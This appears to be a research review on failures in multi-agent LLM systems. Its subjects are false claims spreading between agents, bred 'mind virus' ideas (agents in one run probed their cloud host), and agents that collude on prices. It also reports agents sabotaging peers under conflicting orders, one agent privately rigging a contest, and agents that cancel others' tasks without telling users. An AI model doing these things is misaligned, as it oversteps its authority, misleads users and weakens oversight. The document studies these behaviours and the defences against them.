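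People reviewing a failure afterward can also blame the wrong part of the system. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 58 Magentic-One logs in Who&When and found that in 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator with an error. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, most often the one that browsed the web. The best automated method on Who&When correctly identified the responsible agent in only 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

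### A false claim planted in six frameworks

Planting a mistake removes the doubt about where it began. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted single false claims in small agent groups and modelled their spread. In their model, an agent that holds the claim drops it in each round with probability δ. Each peer that holds the claim passes it to a given reader with probability β. If s is the chance that an agent holds the claim now, and sⱼ is the same chance for each peer j that it reads, then its chance in the next round is

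(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)].

The product is the chance that none of the peers passes the claim on. With β = 0.4, one peer that holds the claim converts an agent 40% of the time, and two convert it 64%.

From this, Xie and colleagues derive a warning sign, which is that a claim held by few agents starts to spread when βρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its links feed back into one another. For five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4, and for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, it is 2. βρ/δ plays much the same role as R in the branching process.

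The warning sign misses errors that spread through one-way chains. Nothing feeds back in such a chain, so ρ is 0 and the rule predicts no growth, however gullible the agents are. Yet in a chain of five agents, the planted item reached 92% of them. The full equation reproduces this result because it tracks the item from one agent to the next.

The evidence for the model is weaker than its close fit suggests. Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from groups of five agents over five rounds, using a random codeword in place of a false claim. A model with two adjustable parameters can easily fit so few data points, and an agent that copies a codeword has not adopted a belief. When the team fitted the model to logs of actual false claims, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

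The main experiment used six frameworks with three or four agents each. Xie and colleagues changed the first agent's standing instructions to include an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved. They then counted the agents that repeated or relied on the notice. In a separate test, they sent a false claim as an ordinary message and counted the runs in which it corrupted the final result.

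| Framework | Network shape | Agents that took up the notice | Runs corrupted by a message posing as policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89% | 85–97% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 98–100% |
| AutoGen | All read all | 100% | 95–100% |
| CAMEL | All read all | 100% | 100% |
| CrewAI | Hub and workers | 100% | 32–52% |
| LangGraph | Hub and workers | 100% | 100% |

The shape of the network affected how fast the notice spread more than how far. The notice moved down the chains one agent at a time, reached all the workers once the hub had it, and reached every agent in the fully connected groups within three steps. It spread even in groups that included a reviewer. An agent that receives such a notice may be unable to tell that it is out of date, so accepting it was not always a lapse.

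In the groups with a hub, a claim planted in the hub reached every agent, while a claim planted in a worker reached on average 16% of the agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. Both averages are below 25%, the share that one agent makes up in a group of four. If the count included the worker where the claim was planted, then that worker often did not voice the claim at all, perhaps because the hub had not called on it. The hub may therefore appear to spread errors more than workers do partly because it decides who speaks.

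The wording of the false claim mattered even more. When Xie and colleagues sent it as a plain message, it corrupted at most 12% of runs in every setting except one, where it corrupted 47%. Adding phrases such as "per company policy" raised the rate to between 85% and 100% in five of the six frameworks. CrewAI and LangGraph connect their agents in the same way, yet the message with these phrases corrupted about half or fewer of CrewAI's runs and all of LangGraph's. An operator therefore cannot judge a group's risk from a diagram of who talks to whom.

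Xie and colleagues also argue that a false claim becomes harder to reverse with time. When they intervened at the second step, the group had produced one round of polluted work, compared with 3.9 rounds at the sixth. But this measure counts work produced before the intervention, so it would rise with any delay. It shows that a later intervention leaves more work to clean up, not whether the agents become more resistant to correction.

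### What a message checker achieved and what it cost

Xie and colleagues then placed a checking layer between the agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass. If a claim contradicts the record, the layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. The layer treats all other claims as uncertain and handles them in one of three modes. The fast mode forwards them with a warning tag, the balanced mode looks up those from central agents, such as a coordinator, and the strict mode looks up all of them.

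The table gives averages over plain and disguised messages for three of the frameworks. In the first row, agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them.

| Protection | Results free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable run | Seconds per usable run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Checking layer, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
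| Checking layer, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Checking layer, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

Tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, are a rough measure of cost. In a related comparison, groups with no protection used about 7,400 tokens and 41 seconds per run, and only 2% of their results were free of the claim. The fast mode thus brought most of the benefit for around three times the cost of an unprotected run, while the strict mode cost nearly eight times as much. Some cases were weaker than the average. In LangGraph, the fast mode kept only 58% of results free of the claim when the message was presented as policy.

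Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the layer to see which ones mattered. When the layer still detected false claims but no longer blocked them, only 3% of results were clean, and the groups used 35,000 tokens per run. Similarly, in the logs that Wang and colleagues studied, a flagged problem usually stayed in the group's plans. Blocking too much also fails, as with AGrail, an existing guardrail that kept 79% of results free of the false claim but left only 11% both clean and usable.

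These results depend on a trustworthy reference. Xie and colleagues built the layer's knowledge base for tasks they had chosen, and a group of agents doing real work may have nothing comparable. The record of confirmed claims could also cause trouble over a longer run. If the layer confirmed the mistaken count of 40 tins, it would return the correct count to its sender as a contradiction. It could also return an accurate new count after a delivery, unless entries were dated and newer ones replaced older ones. Xie and colleagues did not test runs long enough for the facts to change.

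### Better handovers and other network shapes

A less demanding remedy is to improve the form of the handover. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a chain in which work passes from a planner to an executor to a critic. Barrak tested eight configurations of three models on three benchmarks, and traced where errors started and how they spread. Structured handovers, with saved records of who did what, markedly improved accuracy over simple chains. Unlike Xie and colleagues, Barrak studied mistakes the models made themselves. His result fits the logs of CaptainAgent, where garbled handovers ruined many runs. However, a well-structured handover can still contain a wrong number.

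*MedSentry* (2025) planted one agent with a malicious personality, rather than a bad claim, in groups that answered safety-critical medical questions. It compared four group structures: a central coordinator, a decentralised network, layers, and a shared pool of messages. An enforcement agent screened the others and could isolate an offender. Isolation is useful against an agent that keeps causing harm, but it does not correct what the agent has already written. If the operator isolated the stock agent after its mistake, the count of 40 tins would remain in the table.

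Dense connections help a group of agents withstand damaged messages, but they also spread convincing false ones. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), cited by Wang and colleagues, introduced faults into agents' messages across 29,000 runs. Groups with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies, because the information could reach the agents that needed it by another route. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, groups in which every agent read everything accepted a false notice almost at once.

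Agents also notice some planted faults much more often than others. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, agents flagged a tool's explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. A test that plants obvious faults would therefore overestimate how well a group catches less obvious ones.

### Ideas that recruit their own carriers

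A false number spreads because agents use it, but an idea can also spread by prompting agents to pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses* with a simulated coding team of six agents, each with 30 turns. One agent had instructions to promote an idea and could only send private messages. The other five shared files and a list of programming tasks, and each kept a memory file.

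The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the dominance of AI systems over humans. The researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. At the end of a run, each agent learned that its context was about to disappear and had one last turn to write in its memory file. A judge model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted an agent as converted only if its file scored 3, which meant that it clearly advocated the idea.

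Benign ideas spread in most of the models tested. In one team, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted the cause of whales, and some that had not started with this idea began messaging others about a whale-related project. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model adopted the idea of AI dominance, but those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did not. In one case where the idea spread, the agents abandoned their programming and probed the cloud system that hosted them. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so an independent test of the resistant models would be useful.

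The spread was also easy to stop with a brief warning about such ideas in the agents' instructions, which made the agents almost completely immune. Few of the other agents adopted an idea when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass it on. However, the researchers had bred these ideas in fully connected teams, so versions bred for longer routes might spread better.

The researchers searched for ideas that spread well, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often one would arise by accident. An idea could outlast the conversation that introduced it because converted agents wrote it into their memory files. In a second experiment, ideas also passed along a chain of agents that met briefly and had their contexts wiped between sessions. Agents without a task or identity of their own were more susceptible, which may matter for long-lived groups whose members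 spend time idle.

The warning covers a narrow threat, since an agent on guard against ideologies would have no reason to suspect a count of 40 tins. It might also fail against subtler influence. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied how one agent can shift another's dispositions without either noticing. An agent can't reject a message for its content if the content looks harmless. Hostile text can also spread through shared files. Wang and colleagues report that it reached 60% to 80% of agents over up to eight handovers in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (Pulipaka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

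### Longer runs

A group that works for weeks gives mistakes more time to do damage but also has more time to correct them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented rates. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing a mistake, and an uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance per step of permanently ruining the run. If the agents never correct mistakes, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance per step of correcting a mistake, about 60% do. But even with that correction rate, only about 1% of runs would survive 1,000 steps. A correction rate that looks good in a short experiment may be far too low for a long one.

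Real error rates probably don't stay constant. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who inserted wrong answers into a model's record of its earlier work and found that its later answers became less accurate. They also cite a coding agent built on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The coding figures are weaker evidence because failed edits are more common on hard tasks.

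Neither kind of study covers the conditions of a long-lived group well. None of the 95 logged runs changed a shared or outside system, so they contain no case of an agent inheriting the consequences of a predecessor's mistake. Longer logs are also harder to diagnose. In LongRCA, a collection where the root cause lies a median of 48 steps before the end, the best method identified the exact step in 13% of runs. If a group repeatedly summarises its notes, the first mistake may no longer appear in them, so an investigator would need the original logs. The planting experiments measured spread over a few rounds or a few dozen turns, usually from a mistake written to be persuasive. Their spread rates don't measure how often an ordinary mistake survives a week of retelling and rewritten notes.

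Wang and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer. Researchers would vary the number of steps between when an agent observes a fact and when it uses it, and how the agent summarises its notes in between. In the warehouse, the manager could plant a wrong count on Monday and let the ordering agent read it either that afternoon or two weeks later, after several handover notes. The delay would help if agents recounted the shelves and corrected the mistake in the meantime. But if the notes dropped the remark that nobody had verified the count, the ordering agent would have less reason to doubt it after two weeks than on Monday.

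## Experiments on agreement, trust and conflicting goals

The planted claims spread because agents believed what their peers told them. But an agent that doubted every message would also reject corrections. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous behaviour, published experiments on how agents decide whom to believe. The team also tested what happens when all the agents in a group make the same choice, and when their instructions conflict.

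Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents, all running on Claude models. The oldest are Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The newer ones are Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, and Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the more capable Mythos line. Anthropic designed the experiments, ran them on its own models and chose what to publish. Anthropic released no formal paper, appendix or code, as noted in the blog post *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026). The longest runs described lasted 12 hours. The results can show that a failure is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in real use or in a group that works for weeks.

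### When all the agents choose alike

In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game together at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents had no guidance on subject, several of them, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

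Agents that all make the same choice can use up a shared resource. In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon started programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

For example, ten agents might compete for slots on a system that picks among incoming requests at random. If each sends one request a second, each gets a tenth of the slots. An agent that sends 30 a second while the others keep to one gets 77% of them. Once all ten send 30, each gets a tenth again, but the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of ten. If turning requests away also takes bandwidth, the system completes fewer jobs than before.

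This is a coordination failure, because each agent did something that would have helped it if the others had held back. Agents are more likely to all fail to hold back when they are copies of one model, but that may not be the main cause here. A mixed group with the same incentive could also have flooded the queue, and Anthropic does not report results from a mixed group for comparison.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on how to share resources, but adds that the forum's success depends on whether the agents are inclined to cooperate. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

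Agents can also use communication against outsiders. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't prove it, because sellers with equal costs who compete hard also end up at one price, close to cost. Anthropic does not report the price its agents settled on.

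A test by the company Andon Labs offers some outside support. Models from several developers ran competing vending machines for a simulated year, each with the goal of making more money than the rest. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Copies of a model can still act differently if software makes part of the choice at random. In the queue, each agent could wait a random number of seconds after a refusal, and longer after each further refusal. An earlier Anthropic project used randomness to divide up testing. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 worked on one codebase for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions. By default, each agent ran its own random sample of the tests, so the group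 still covered all the files.

That project also showed the limits of this approach. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was a single large task, and Anthropic says every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes.

### Sharing the work

Copies of the same model can find different things if they divide the work differently. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent made the final decision on whether each finding was new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

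With Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 and used 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings came from parts of the projects that the independent agents had not been told to search. Counting only the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, although it used about four times as many tokens. With Opus 4.8, the group found 41 flaws and the independent agents 14, with three in common, according to a reader's notes on the LessWrong forum, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*. An operator with only one model might therefore find more flaws by running it both as a group and as independent agents. Some of the difference may be chance, though, because two runs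 of the same group might also overlap little if the projects contain many flaws. Anthropic does not report how many false findings the agents caught in one another's work, so it is unclear how well they checked it.

Anthropic tested agents that, unlike the bug hunters, depended on one another's results. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. They submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the main version.

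As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, groups running on these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively and completed few of them. Their agents worked in the same files, so they often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Groups running on Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 5 merged most of their pull requests.

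Merging more code did not always mean working together more closely. Anthropic also measured code sharing. If an agent wrote a proportion p of a file, other agents wrote 1 − p. The agent's score is the average of 1 − p over its files, with each file weighted by p. An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another scores

(1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.13.

An agent that had written only 1% of the second file would score about 0.01, so a tiny edit to a colleague's file barely counts. By this measure, the typical agent on Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by keeping its files almost entirely to itself. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high level of sharing.

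Isolation limits how far a mistake can spread, but an agent that never opens other agents' files won't notice their mistakes. A high merge rate is therefore poor evidence that a group is checking its own work. The finished games were bad whichever model the agents used.

Changing how the agents were organised also made little difference. Anthropic tried letting them form their own teams, telling them which teams to form, and naming one agent as chief executive whose assignments the others should follow. *The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the others could ignore the chief executive without consequence because it could not cancel their work or control a budget. This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not test a coordinator with real powers.

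### One liar, and one agent who knows better

In Anthropic's lie-detection test, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about things it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

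The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. When two scouts disagreed about a route, a report from a third who had seen it could show which was wrong. Anthropic compared the agents with a policy of trusting every report and a policy of dropping a scout once its reports had contradicted those of two others. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, accuracy on the route decisions fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

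An objection in the notes on LessWrong is that real agents may have many more sources, some of which may collude. A test suggested there would use 30 to 50 sources, with a growing share telling the same false story. A listener that only counted contradictions would eventually drop the honest sources.

Anthropic's other test of trust used hidden profiles, a design from research on human groups. Four agents discussed a decision with two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but the full set, including facts known only to individual members, favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the right option in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with between 17% and 36% for the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

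With only two options, guessing at random would have been right half the time. The weaker groups did worse because their discussion reinforced the misleading facts they shared. Human groups fail in the same way, either because the member with the missing fact never mentions it or because nobody presses the point once a consensus has formed. An operator can address the first problem by having each agent write down what it knows before the discussion starts, but this would not help if the others read the fact and ignore it.

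Being more suspicious of dissenters helps an agent in the scout test, because the source that contradicts the others is lying. It hurts in the hidden-profile test, where the member whose evidence points the other way in the group discussion is right.

Checking where each claim came from works better than counting how many agents make it. In the warehouse, three agents say the shelf holds 40 tins and a fourth says 480, and one of the two numbers is right. If each agent had counted the tins independently and was right 90% of the time, the odds would favour 40 by 81 to 1. But if the three had all read the same entry in the stock table, and that entry was also right 90% of the time, they would count as one source and the odds would be even. A checking agent that counts votes would accept 40 tins in both cases.

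Mythos 5 did well in both tests, so a model can become better at rejecting lies without becoming worse at accepting inconvenient facts. Anthropic warns about a cruder remedy, making an agent more suspicious of everyone, but it did not run both tests on an agent changed in this way. The trade-off between rejecting lies and accepting inconvenient facts is therefore inferred from the designs of the two tests, not measured.

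Anderson describes a case in which training may have had such a side effect. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending business. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the training out of Opus 4.8. However, the company also blamed the model's training for business tasks, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the training to resist hostile agents.

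People use their own judgement to decide whom to trust, but as Anthropic notes, they also have reputations, courts and peer review, which penalise unreliable claims or expose them to challenge. Agents mostly have nothing similar. A long-lived group could keep a record of whose claims turned out to be right, but a good record would be less reassuring if the claims had never been checked against outside evidence. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study, suggests that models may also shield a peer they are asked to assess, so a check could fail even when the information is good.

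### Three agents with incompatible orders

For its experiment on conflicting goals, Anthropic ran three instances of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. All three could access a fourth machine, which held a program written in Python. Each was instructed to rewrite the program in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) and started with no information about the others. Anthropic did 120 runs per model and observed each for four hours.

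All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage those agents. They stopped one another's programs, revoked one another's access and disguised their own activity. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds.

| How the run ended | What happened | Where Anthropic saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | Common with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
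| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part | Some runs |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to stand down or on another way to settle | 98% of runs with Mythos 5 |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going after four hours | Dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |

Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents worked out that their orders conflicted, removed their sabotage, apologised in text files or commit messages, and asked a human to step in.

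The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Anthropic counted as truces some runs in which one agent first locked the others out and later reversed this. An operator who saw only the final state would have missed the period when two of the three agents could not work. In a real system, stopping another agent's program could also permanently destroy data.

More capable agents were better at understanding the conflict and also at winning it. Anthropic suspects the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider what the others were trying to do. The Mythos models often found a way to shut their peers out before looking for an agreement. The LessWrong notes, which take their results from Anthropic's charts, rank Sonnet 5 second to Mythos 5 in truces. They conclude from this, and from a comparison of Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, that more intelligent models are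 not always better at ending a conflict.

Some truces created a different problem, because the agents settled a question that belonged to their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. In one of these, the Rust agent expected to win and, in its private reasoning, looked for measures that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up the work their users had assigned. No outcome could have satisfied all three users, since their orders were incompatible, but the agents left them out of the decision. Monitoring the group for conflict would not have revealed this, because the three agents agreed.

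Anthropic created this conflict deliberately, although it says that behaviour in real use inspired the experiment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes a similar case from internal use. A setup fault sometimes started several agents in the same work directory, where they shared files and usage limits for an outside service. The agents stopped one another's programs and took steps to protect their own. They were all solving maths problems, so the conflict arose without opposing goals. They wrongly thought a safety filter was shutting them down. Anthropic's monitoring found only this instance in the internal traffic it covered.

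Four hours is too short to show whether a truce lasts. In the two-week compiler project, 16 agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions, or about 125 each. If an agent agreed to a truce in one session and its successor did not find a record of it, the successor might start the conflict again. A written truce could also outlast its purpose, for example if a human chose one language but the agents' notes still contained an instruction to leave the program alone.

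### A test with models from other developers

Developers publish few tests of how agents treat one another, so outside tests are valuable. Anderson looked at system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and found only some basic tests of multi-agent ability for Claude Opus 5 and a competition between simulated vending businesses.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler conflict with 17 models from six developers. In each of 268 cases, an existing task was using something that the agent needed for a new one, such as memory, a network port or a meeting room. The agent had enough access to stop the existing task, but nobody had authorised it to. To check that the conflict was real, the researchers confirmed that the new task worked when the resource was free, had problems when it was occupied, and worked again once it was released.

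In 44.5% of runs, the agent completed its own task and the existing task failed. One agent, asked to book a room for eight people, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get it. It then told the user the room was booked without mentioning the meeting.

The researchers ran the models through three harnesses, in 30 combinations. The table shows some of them, along with the average for all 30.

| Model and harness | Deliberately interfered | Finished while the existing task failed |
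|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 31.6% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 43.2% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 68.3% | 53.8% |
| GLM-4.7, Claude Code | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Code | 61.4% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Code | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| Average of all 30 | 57.1% | 44.5% |

Here too, newer or larger models did not reliably interfere less. GLM-5.3 interfered only slightly more often than the older GLM-4.7, but it completed far more takeovers. A weak agent may stop another task and still fail at its own, and the last column does not count such runs.

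Simple programs checked whether each task had succeeded, so the last column does not depend on an AI judge. The middle column depends on judgements by Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the models tested, and AI judges can favour models similar to themselves. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 98% of them.

The agents often interfered knowingly. They explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. Of the runs in which an agent reported the conflict, only 19.4% ended with the agent stopping to let the user decide.

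In 31.9% of the completed takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final answer mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. This matters for mutual monitoring because a checking agent is also an existing task that uses resources. If the warehouse's ordering agent stopped the nightly review to free memory and then reported only that its orders had gone through, nobody reading that report would learn that the review had stopped.

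ClashBench and Anthropic's experiment measure different parts of a conflict. The existing task in ClashBench could not object or propose a truce, so the test measures only how an agent treats something in its way. Anthropic's agents could respond, and many runs that began with sabotage ended in agreement. Neither test estimates how often agents get into conflict in practice, because the researchers built a conflict into every run. ClashBench also ran most cases only once per combination, so some of the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

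The researchers then added a sentence telling the agents that they were in a shared environment and should avoid affecting existing work. The share of runs in which the existing task failed and the new one succeeded fell only to 38.2%. Telling the agents that they could stop local programs if necessary raised it by about six points. The instructions changed what the agents did after recognising a conflict, but barely changed how often they recognised one. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing limits outside the agent, for example by isolating tasks and giving each agent only the access it needs. An agent that cannot stop another's program has to find a different solution or report that it is stuck.

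## Simulated societies run for days and weeks

Anthropic's conflict runs lasted only four hours. Some researchers instead run agents in an invented town for days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days each. It reports that Smallville, a 2023 Stanford simulation, covered at most seven simulated days, and that Project Sid, set in the game Minecraft, ran for four hours. Akkil, Kokku and their colleagues all work for Emergence AI, which owns the platform and has an interest in showing that short tests miss important failures. They released the prompts and logs, so outsiders can check their work.

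### A town with rationed energy

The town has more than 40 places and over 120 tools, many of which work only in one place. Each agent has a job, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist. It also has three kinds of memory: a searchable log that the software keeps of events and conversations, a diary in which the agent sums up its experience, and a record of its history with every other agent, including how far it trusts them. An agent can therefore still distrust another long after their quarrel has left its context window.

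An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. Agents can recharge only at home, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits. To earn more, agents present their achievements to their peers, who vote on who deserves a grant. Each presentation must include evidence, such as a published article. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. One theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten.

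The agents govern themselves by vote. A proposal passes if 70% of all agents support it, and the proposer counts as a supporter. In a town of ten, the proposer needs six of the other nine. If only living agents count toward the total, three survivors would all have to agree. A vote can add rules and tools, create an agent, or permanently remove one.

The rules ban violence, theft and arson, but the prompt also lists punching and intimidation among the ways to restore "Influence", one of an agent's four needs, before adding that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's job description recommends physical confrontations. A violent agent may therefore be playing a role that the prompt suggested, so the towns are a poor guide to how the same models would behave under a plain ban.

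### Five towns, four models

Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The jobs, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five towns.

| Town | Alive at the end | Voting | New constitutional articles | Posts published | Violence, theft and arson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 | 249 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Moderate, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 281 | Steady rise throughout |
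| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Most votes, about 55% in favour | 15 | 360 | Fast rise, then a plateau |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | No votes | 0 | 12 | Very little |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 | 18 | Fast rise until all died |

On its first day, the Claude town passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Akkil and colleagues call the result stable deliberative government, but the town's approval rate was 98%, and by their own guideline a rate above 85% suggests rubber-stamping. The 98% may exaggerate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically at the sixth vote in favour, so opponents may often have had no chance to vote.

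The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. An agent would tell several peers that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the ledger showed it had credits left. The audit confirmed 18 such messages there, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. However, a plea sent to five peers counts as five messages, and all the deception flagged in the Claude town came from about six episodes. Each agent's prompt showed the rough credit level of every other resident, so the recipients had some evidence that these pleas were false.

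In the Gemini town, the agents held long philosophical conversations about elaborate stories with no basis in the town's records, while the fighting and arson continued. The town's approval rate was in the range that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy. An operator who watched only the votes would have rated it above the Claude town.

Nobody voted in the GPT-5-mini town, and all activity stopped after about a week. Agents can die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so all ten must have run out of energy. This looks more like a common-cause failure than a cascade, because there was little violence or contact between the agents, and all ten were copies of one model that neglected the same need.

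The mixed town had a silent failure. As agents died, the others voted to create a new one called Lux. The town hall's administrator, a separate AI model that carries out the agents' decisions, marked the proposal as implemented, but no new agent appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival. Two of them published a welcome letter describing the increase from three members to four as a gain in Byzantine fault tolerance. Every agent's prompt included a list of residents that would have shown that Lux did not exist.

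### How the Grok town died

At 18:25 on the first day, Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and Anchor punched back within the minute. About an hour later, the resource strategist Flora threatened Anchor and then stole its credits, and Anchor threatened to put a bounty on Flora. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the rules. The chains of punches, threats and thefts continued for the rest of the run.

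An AI classifier flagged 51 violations on the first day and 399 by the fifth. These counts include failed attempts and agents' later mentions of what they had done. Akkil and colleagues say the whole population died within four days, but their daily record of violations continues to a sixth date.

The agents more likely died because they stopped earning credits than because of fighting or theft alone. Grants required evidence of work, and the Grok agents published only 18 posts. Even if all ten had lived for just four days, they would have averaged about 0.45 posts per agent per day, compared with 1.7 in the Claude town. Arson may also have kept some agents from recharging, because a burning building stays closed for four hours. Fighting alone does not explain the deaths, since the classifier flagged 1,018 violations in the Gemini town, where everyone survived, and only 23 in the GPT-5-mini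 town, where everyone died. Theft cannot starve a whole town because it only moves credits from one agent to another. This explanation is a reconstruction, because Akkil and colleagues trace the start of the violence but not the individual deaths.

### Does conduct depend on the neighbours?

Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model broke the rules in its own town and in the mixed one. They conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, and call the resulting change "normative drift".

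| Model | Share of actions that broke a rule, own town | Same share, mixed town | Violations in the mixed town | Agents in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 | 2 |

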